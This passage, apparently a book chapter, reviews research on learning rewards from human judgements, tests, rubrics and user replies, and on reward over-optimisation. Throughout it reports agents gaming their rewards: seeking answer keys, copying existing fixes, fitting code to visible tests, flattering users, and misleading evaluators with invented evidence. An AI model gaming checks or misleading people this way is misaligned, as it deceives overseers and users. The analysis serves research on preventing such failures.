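A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. The boat showed that an agent can outscore human players in a racing game without racing. The upgraded ticket disproved the assumption that each airline task had only one acceptable outcome. If an agent deletes one person's inbox, that is enough to show that agents with access to email can do such damage.

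Case reports are a poor guide to how often something happens, because people choose which cases to report. Lehman and colleagues were collecting surprises, so their contributors had no reason to send in the many runs in which evolution did roughly what everyone expected. If one developer runs 10,000 tasks, sees five exploits and publishes them all, while another sees 500 and publishes the five most interesting, readers see five cases from each. The web-research case is better than most because Anthropic reported that the model sought the answer key on 18 of 1,266 questions, or about 1.4%, but that figure applies only to one model on unusually hard questions. According to The Decoder, such cases were more than three times as common when several copies of the model worked together as when one worked alone.

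It is also hard to tell from one case why an agent did something. Ofria's programs looked deceptive but had no motives. Opus 4.5 wrote that a customer's situation was heartbreaking and then found a way around the rule, but it might have done the same for a customer who wanted to catch a football match. Anthropic could test the empathy explanation by changing only the customer's reason for travelling. Its comparison of two policy wordings was an experiment of this kind, so it reveals more than the model's remarks do.

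To measure how often agents exploit flaws, researchers have to choose the tasks and define what counts as an exploit before they see what the agents do.

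## Training experiments with rewards learned from human judgements

Researchers can define failure in advance by choosing a game that keeps score and hiding the score from the agent during training. The agent learns only from people's judgements of its play, and the researchers then check how it scored. Because the score stands in for what the user wants, they can measure how far the learned reward departs from it. This check isn't possible for a task that has no score, such as managing someone's inbox.

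### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose Nora's agent writes two drafts of the refusal to Hale and she picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each draft a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to write drafts that score highly. As the agent improves, it starts writing kinds of draft Nora has never seen, so she compares some of those too, and the developers update the reward model.

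The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives draft A the score r_A and draft B the score r_B, the predicted probability that Nora prefers A is

P(A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If the reward model scores draft A at 1.2 and draft B at 0.2, the formula gives A a probability of 0.73 of being chosen. Training reduces a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the draft she chose. If she picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31, and the correction is larger. In a simplified version in which training changes the two scores directly, one step of size 1 after she picks A raises A to 1.47 and lowers B to −0.07, so the predicted probability of A rises to 0.82. After she picks B, the same step leaves A at 0.47 and B at 0.93, and the probability of A falls to 0.39. Training a real reward model changes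 the weights of its network instead, which also changes the scores of similar drafts, so a few thousand choices can train it to score millions of drafts.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every draft's score would not change the result. A single choice shows which of two drafts Nora prefers, but not how much she prefers it. She would reject a clumsy draft in favour of a good one, and she would reject a draft containing her account number just as firmly. Each choice gives the reward model the same kind of information, although including the account number is a far worse mistake than clumsy writing. The model can learn that difference only from further comparisons and from how consistently she chooses.

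### Robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could train agents on complex tasks with a practical amount of human work. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually chose the better one within five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, about five hours of work, with more mixed results. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

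The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task they did not know how to score. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They used comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people were more consistent when comparing. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, a simple tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally went on and on. The reward model had learned only part of the aim from early play, and the agent optimised that part.

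In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at where learned rewards go wrong. Their agents first imitated an expert's play in nine games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of their play. In most runs a program, rather than a person, made the comparisons, always preferring the clip with more points. Reward models trained this way generally followed the true score well. Those trained on human choices followed it in Enduro and, over longer stretches of play, in Q\*bert and Hero, but not in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge.

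Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, but these seriously harmed performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. The other problems arose because the labelers were trying to teach the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by their standard when it missed the ball and got an easy hit after the restart. A coach might well praise a beginner for staying alive or hitting the ball, but an agent that treats this praise as the whole aim of the game has no reason to move on to anything harder.

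In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their true score collapsed. The reward models had been good enough for the first agents because new comparisons corrected them during training. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continued human feedback prevents it in Atari games. This depends on the person recognising the exploit, which is fairly easy when it is clearly visible on the screen.

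### Language models and over-optimisation

By 2022, researchers had applied the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to general-purpose language models. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking provided several comparisons, six if it covered four answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers with a higher predicted reward.

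Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT also made things up less often, 21% of the time against 41% for GPT-3. But most of the comparisons used to train the reward involved answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The feedback therefore reflected the current model's behaviour less closely than in the Atari experiments, and it was unclear how far developers could safely optimize a model for the learned reward.

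In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth, because asking people at every stage would have cost too much. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

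They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 when the two give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

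- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends back down. Both depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would give the following results.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
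| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this experiment, the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 60,000 is worse than its top-scoring answer out of ten, although the proxy scores it higher. The curve has the shape that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had derived for incomplete proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it at 60,000, so it correctly predicted results that had not been used to choose it.

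Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold scores, half of any gain it predicted would still be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

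Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise noticeably more. A penalty for moving away from the original model had roughly the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

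Later work supports the general shape of the curve more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, it found that the formula from reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Over-optimisation still occurred without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not remove it.

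Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K on how far the model may change, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. Increasing either one therefore stops helping once it exceeds the other. The three researchers tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the best achievable gain is proportional to √(ln M), that 500-fold increase in comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

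The fit was very good, and stayed good when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They distinguish √(ln M) from ln M less well, and not at all for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the rule on human preferences or on a model trained by reinforcement learning, since they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

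Using a model as the gold judge also hides a problem with human labellers, who, as Gao and colleagues point out, may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand from an earlier experiment, which learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In such a case, the reward model may predict people's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what they want.

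### What approval rewards

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI's checks did not stop the update from reaching a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

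Comparing a model before and after training gives better evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) made this comparison for RLHF and found that the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", claims without evidence, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). In Nora's inbox, the agent might palter by reporting that it "replied to all three clients" when the replies only said that she was busy.

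In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid evaluators more for being right.

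| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's correctness, but the model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

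In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the study's training set-up that made it unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. In the question task, the code cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have found the right answer in what remained. The critics reran only the version with the general reward model. After they fixed the bugs and used a newer language model, training greatly improved the answers and no longer seemed to teach the model to mislead.

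So the study by Wen and colleagues is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models deceptive. It may still be informative about a narrower case, in which a model cannot find the right answer but is still rewarded for convincing people. The models in the study mostly could not get the right answer, so persuasion was the main way left to earn more reward. Agents will sometimes be in that position by accident, because a document is missing or a task is too hard, and the developer may not notice. The LessWrong version of the critique states that it disputes this evidence, not the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

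### Help for the judge

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for results that people cannot judge unaided. People train an agent on a simpler task, then use it to help them judge the next agent. Someone judging a novel could have agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. In the discussion under Vika's announcement, Leike describes a version in which one agent proposes a plan, another names the plan's greatest weakness, and a person decides how serious that weakness is. The help has to cover every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. If each of ten agents in a row kept 95% of what the user wanted and nothing restored what was lost, only about 60% would remain. Agents trained to look for one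 another's mistakes might keep the loss much smaller.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Of these experiments, the backflip best supports the assumption that judging is easier than doing. The researchers could not have steered the robot through a flip or written a reward for one, but they could recognize a good one in a two-second clip. InstructGPT also supports the assumption, since rankings by 40 contractors improved answers to a wide range of requests.

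The results on the question task in Wen and colleagues' study are much less favourable. Even before reinforcement learning, the disputed part of the experiment, evaluators were wrong about 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For choices this narrow, Leike and colleagues had counted on an explanation to help the judge. The evaluators got an explanation with every answer, but it came from a model that argued for whichever answer it had picked, and they had three minutes for a passage of around 5,000 tokens. The answer key came from groups of readers with no time limit, so people could judge the answers well if they had long enough. A user who has an agent answer her email to save time is unlikely to spend that long on every reply.

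Even a good judge may not be good enough, because an agent tries many answers in training and can find the ones the judge gets wrong. Suppose that only one wrong answer in 1,000 would fool Nora. She will almost certainly catch any single wrong answer, but if an agent tries 10,000 of them, about ten will get past her and the reward will favour them. Fresh comparisons can correct this only if she recognises the mistake when she sees it again. The endless rally in Pong was easy to recognise, but a program that fails only on an unusual input can look right every time she reads it.

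## Training experiments with tests, checklists and user replies as rewards

Running a program may expose a fault that a reader would miss. Tests do this quickly and without a human judge, so developers rely on them heavily to train coding agents. The method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* because the reward depends on an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded, rather than on the judgment of a person or a model of a person. Many of the tests come from repairs that people have already made.

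### Turning an old repair into a training task

Suppose the developer of the online shop fixed the double discount herself last year. Her *pull request*, a proposed change for the maintainers to review and merge into the project, contained the repair and a new test that expects £54. To turn it into a training task, a program removes the repair and the test, then gives an agent the faulty code and the description of the bug. When the agent has finished, the program puts the test back and runs it. The agent earns a reward of 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise.

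*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a system that builds such tasks automatically from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The system keeps a task only if its tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the original repair. This shows that the tests distinguish the faulty code from that one repair, but they may still reject a different repair that works or accept one that doesn't.

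OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests reject good work because programmers write them to confirm one specific change, not to set a standard that any correct solution would meet. The Qwen team found some extreme cases. In one, the instruction was just "do-while loop", but the tests also required an operator that nobody had mentioned. In another, the instruction referred to comments in a private chat channel. In a third, the agent had to stop a program from crashing when an optional component was missing, but the tests checked unrelated plasma physics calculations. In a fourth, the test accepted only a message that contained the original programmer's spelling mistake.

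To filter out such tasks, the team had an agent explore each project and decide whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. When checked against human labels, the agent was better at judging clarity, scoring 91% to 95% on a measure that combines false alarms with missed cases, than at judging whether the tests matched, where it scored 75% to 81%. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a developer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look hard may be keeping broken ones.

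### What maintainers make of code that passes

Even a fair test covers only part of what a maintainer wants. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed all of the original developers' tests, which were hidden from it, in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task.

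The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and four passing changes is a small sample. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 GitHub issues with tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, and mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had merged.

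The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (35 points without it), and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Many of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

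The comparison favors the agents in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and all four of the passing changes from 2025 had this fault. But it also puts them at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the remaining faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different today.

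Expert judgement can also vary. Reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although maintainers of the same projects had once merged all of them. Some changes may have become outdated, and the reviewers could not run the usual automatic checks. Even so, a reward based on one maintainer's verdict would depend a good deal on chance.

### Three demands on a reward

*The Verification Horizon* judges a reward by whether it is scalable, faithful and robust. A *scalable* reward takes little enough computation to use on every attempt in training. A *faithful* one reflects most of what the user wants, and a *robust* one stays faithful as the agent learns to score well on it. The Qwen team argues that most rewards meet only two of the three criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly hard to fool, but check only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge is scalable and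 can consider much more, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Expert reviewers do well on faithfulness and robustness, but paying them to read millions of attempts would be too expensive.

The team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers as their agents improve. It calls reward hacking an inevitable result of continued optimisation, but the theorem it cites, by Skalse and colleagues, proves less than that. The study's experiments, which try four rewards, each on a different kind of work, support the conclusion better.

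### Tests with a monitor for shortcuts

The first experiments used tests as the reward for repairing code from GitHub. The Qwen team had already deleted later versions of the code from each project's history, where an agent might find the repair, and had cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. An automatic review still found that the agent had retrieved an existing solution, such as the original pull request, in 4.32% of runs. These runs passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs, so training would tend to make retrieval more common.

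Other shortcuts were more common but showed no clear benefit. The agent shaped its code around visible tests in 30% of runs, and only 51.62% of those runs passed. These figures do not prove that a shortcut caused a pass or a failure, since an agent may turn to shortcuts mainly on certain kinds of task. But retrieving the accepted repair almost certainly does cause passes, because a copy of it will normally pass the tests that came with it.

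The team then added a monitor to the training. It checked each run's commands, web requests and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when it found one. Periodically, another agent looked through recent runs for new tricks to add to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the other two.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
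|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, clean passes rose by 20 points while the overall pass rate fell by almost eight. A developer who looked only at the test results would therefore have chosen the model trained without it. In the run without the monitor, clean passes dropped sharply late in training, although the overall pass rate could still rise.

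The monitor that decides which passes count as "clean" also shaped the training, so an agent that had learned a trick missing from the monitor's list would still score as clean. The regular search for new tricks makes this less likely, but it also relies on a model to detect them. A review of a sample of the clean passes by maintainers who knew nothing of the monitor would have been stronger evidence.

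Looking up a repair is also not always wrong. If a newer version of the shop's software had already fixed the double discount, the developer would want the agent to find that fix. The Qwen team penalises the lookup because it wants the model to learn to repair code that has no published fix. A model trained this way might become less likely to search when its user would want it to, and the study's benchmarks would not detect that.

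### Checklists for web pages

Tests are less useful for a web page, which can run without errors and still look bad. The Qwen team had language models score pages against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria. More than a third covered whether the page works, and the rest covered things like content, layout and ease of use.

Judges using these checklists ranked eight page-writing models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But when they compared two individual pages, they agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 cases. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. The low agreement matters for training because reinforcement learning rewards the agent page by page, whereas errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking of models.

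Suppose Nora asks for a page where clients can book a site visit. The "Book" button looks fine in a screenshot, and the code contains a plausible function for it, but clicking the button does nothing. A judge that sees only the screenshot and the code may award full marks. When the team trained a model with such static judges, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score without improving the pages.

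The team instead had the judge score pages on how they worked in use. A model plans a list of actions, such as filling in the form and pressing the button. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and the judge scores the recording together with the code. Training on this reward kept code length stable and gave better scores on new tasks. In a separate test, the team generated four pages per request, kept the one this judge scored highest and trained an intermediate model on the selected pages. The model's score on an internal benchmark with human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

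*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, developed at Ant Group, that infers a web application's behaviour from its source code without operating the page. The application earns 0 if its format or code is invalid, 0.1 if it would fail when run, and between 0.2 and 1 otherwise, losing points for each requirement it does not meet. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the pass rate on one benchmark by 14.4 points, to 41.25%. Extra code earns nothing unless it leads the judge to conclude that the page meets a requirement, which may discourage padding.

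### What users say next

Users already judge an agent's work when they reply to it. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and experienced software engineers at its own company. A language model then labelled what each user message implied about the assistant's preceding work. For example, "Revert to the previous colors" is negative. The model had to identify the words that justified each label and choose neutral when in doubt.

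This produced 535,737 annotated rounds. Excluding the opening messages, which come before the assistant has done anything, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People mostly moved on to the next task when they were satisfied and complained when they weren't. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about mistakes in carrying out the work, 21.1% about misunderstood requests, 8.9% about things the assistant had left out and 6.3% about things it had done without being asked.

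The team could have trained a reward model on these labels, but expected a stronger agent to exploit it. Instead it trained the assistant directly on the recorded conversations, with a version of KTO, a method based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The usual training on comparisons needs two answers to the same request, while KTO can learn from a single answer that somebody liked or disliked. For each stretch of the assistant's work S that drew praise or a complaint, the method calculates

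r(S) = ln π(S) − ln π₀(S),

where π(S) is the probability that the model in training gives to that stretch and π₀(S) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. If training has made the work twice as likely, r is ln 2, or about 0.69. The method compares r with a running average z of recent values. For praised work it increases σ(β(r − z)), and for criticised work σ(−β(r − z)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the model reacts. Praised work therefore becomes more likely relative to the average, and criticised work less likely. The model simply learns to imitate the neutral rounds.

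For comparison, the team trained a model to imitate the conversations without using the labels. On SWE-bench Verified, this imitation model solved 54.2% of tasks and the KTO model solved 59.8%. On an internal benchmark of software work, the imitation model scored 14.8% and the KTO model 28.1%. The KTO model also did better on the other three benchmarks. When the KTO model failed at a task, it wasted less effort and communicated better, according to a model that graded its runs.

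Giving less weight to criticised work was less reliable. Ordinary imitation averaged 41.8% over three benchmarks. Leaving out the criticised rounds lowered the average to 37.2%, and counting them at half weight lowered it to 35.1%, but a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. The team infers that rejected work still contains much worth learning. This is plausible, since an assistant may complete nine steps correctly before it changes the wrong button. But the scores vary so irregularly with the weight that small differences between these runs are weak evidence.

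Of the four rewards in the study, this one comes closest to the user's intention, but the team measured its success mainly on software benchmarks. The results show that users' complaints can help a model solve such tasks, but not how much more satisfied the engineers would be with the new assistant. The model also had little opportunity to optimize for the reward, because the conversations were already complete and it could not try thousands of replies to find out which ones pleased people.

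Neutral rounds are also ambiguous, because an engineer who hasn't noticed a fault goes on to the next job just as a satisfied one does. The model then learns to imitate the faulty work. The engineers in this study could at least read the code. If Nora used a coding assistant to build her booking page, she would notice the dead button but not that the page stored her clients' addresses where anyone could read them.

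### An agent that inspects the whole project

An agent may also have to write a complete program from a description, where any fixed set of tests covers only some of the ways to do the job. For such tasks, the Qwen team used another agent as a judge, which turned the description into a checklist, inspected and ran the code, and gave an overall score. To evaluate the judge, the team took 104 tasks that had tests, collected up to four attempts at each from different models, and checked whether the attempt the judge scored highest also did best on the tests.

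At first the judge often read the code without running it. Later it fixed the faults before grading the work, reused tests that the other agent had written, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. The team had to rewrite the judge's instructions to prevent each of these habits.

| Version of the instructions | Judge's favourite did best on the tests | Rank agreement with the tests (1 = perfect, 0 = none) |
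|---|---|---|
| 1: run tests | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| 2: check that the whole program works | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| 3: do not repair or defend the code | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| 4: read only what is needed | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| 5: long lists of further rules | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The team attributes the fall in the last row to instructions too detailed for the judge to follow. With 104 tasks, however, the drop from 67.4% to 59.6% is a difference of about eight tasks, and the rank agreement hardly changed. The judge picked the best attempt more often with the fourth version than with the first, but the average gap in test scores between the best attempt and the judge's choice was no smaller (0.089 with the fourth version, 0.086 with the first).

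Filtering training data with the judge helped modestly. A model that scored 11.41 before training scored 21.61 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen attempts and 23.52 after training on the same number approved by the judge. Training on all 19,050 attempts, without the judge, raised the score to 24.75. The judge is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or training is expensive. The team introduced the judge because tests could not cover such projects, but then used tests to measure its accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the judge detects what tests miss.

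### Rubrics for letters, stories and advice

Rubrics come from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Developers use them as rewards when a task has no correct answer to compare with. Nora's letter refusing Hale's free changes might have this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Refuses the free changes | 5 |
| Is polite | 3 |
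| Offers another way forward | 2 |
| Reveals another client's business | −10 |

A judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the total points for the criteria marked yes, divided by the sum of the positive points. A polite refusal that offers paid changes scores 10/10, or 1. The same letter scores 0 if it mentions what another client is building. A blunt refusal scores 0.5. A charming letter that offers a way forward but never refuses also scores 0.5, even though Hale would take it as a yes.

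*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this kind of trade by marking some criteria as essential and giving a reward of 0 to any answer that fails one. The method, developed at Huawei for questions about images, also relies on the judge's opinion as little as possible. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. Models trained this way scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded for the final answer alone, depending on the training data.

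Such precautions are needed because a judge's mistakes affect training differently from evaluation. Yu and colleagues point out that a mistake in grading a fixed set of answers only adds noise, but using the grades as rewards pushes the model to exploit any consistent mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier project in which models fooled the judge by adding long assessments of their own work. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models trained on medical and scientific rubrics learned to satisfy the judge used in training, but a stronger judge found no matching improvement in their answers.

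One remedy is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of each checklist at every training step, and works best when it drops between 30% and 50% of the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this leaves the rubric's faults in place, and tries to repair them before training starts. For example, dropout would not help Nora if her rubric had never mentioned other clients, because it can't add a missing criterion.

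Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared the stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion to the rubric and gave it half of the total weight. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward had climbed steadily while the stories hardly improved. With the changing rubric, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

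Random dropout did less well in the same study. Compared with a fixed rubric, it raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained model from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. The annotators compared the new stories only with the untrained model's, so the evidence that the changing rubric beats a fixed one comes from AI judges.

### Errors that an agent can learn to use

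The Qwen team says that checking a solution used to be easier than producing one, but that for coding agents checking is now harder. If so, one of the two assumptions of the 2018 research programme no longer holds for an important kind of work. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues seem to contradict this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 different language models as judges, and then had three of the strongest models available grade the results.

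Models trained with a cheap judge, Google's Gemma 4 26B, scored on average one point out of 100 below the best result in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost almost 99% less than grading with the strong models would have. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they did not train any model with the three strongest judges, so nobody knows how much better those would have done. Still, several inexpensive judges were good enough for useful training. Training with the judge that agreed most with the strong models did not always produce the best model.

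The disagreement is smaller once we separate a judge's random mistakes from its consistent ones. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one in ten faulty repairs to the shop's discount. If it does so at random, a faulty repair earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 1, so training favours correct repairs. Suppose instead that the judge always passes faulty repairs that just return £54 for one particular basket, and that these make up one in ten of the faulty repairs. The error rate starts out the same, but this special case earns 1 every time and is easier to write than a real repair, so training makes it more common and the error rate rises.

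*Checking the Checkers* (2026) expresses the random case in a formula. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which the verifier passes wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it fails correct ones. The difference in average reward between a correct and a wrong answer is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If both rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so the reward is 40% weaker but still favors right answers on average. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. If they also depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, the model can learn to produce that feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for rubric judges. It treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training.

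| Study | Errors in the reward | Can the model learn to use them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier experiment by three of Plesner's group | Random reversals of test results, up to 20% | No | Within about one point of training without errors |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whatever mistakes real judges make on rubrics | Possibly, but not tested separately | Good results with several cheap judges, failure with some others |
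| *The Verification Horizon* | Tests that accept copied solutions, judges that favour long code | Yes | Clean passes fall late in training unless a monitor intervenes |
| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) | Consistent errors on outputs with a certain property | Yes, for some properties | Slower learning, an early halt or collapse, depending on the error |

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that a verifier's overall error rate is not enough to predict how training will go. Plesner and colleagues' results fit this well. On the hard medical questions, two judges each scored 0.76 for agreement with the strong models, where 1 is perfect. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best models, but training with Qwen3 8B, which was grading a model of its own type, left that model worse than before. The researchers do not identify the cause, and they say they ran no dedicated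 test for biases a model could exploit. The strong models that graded the results may also share some biases with the judges used in training.

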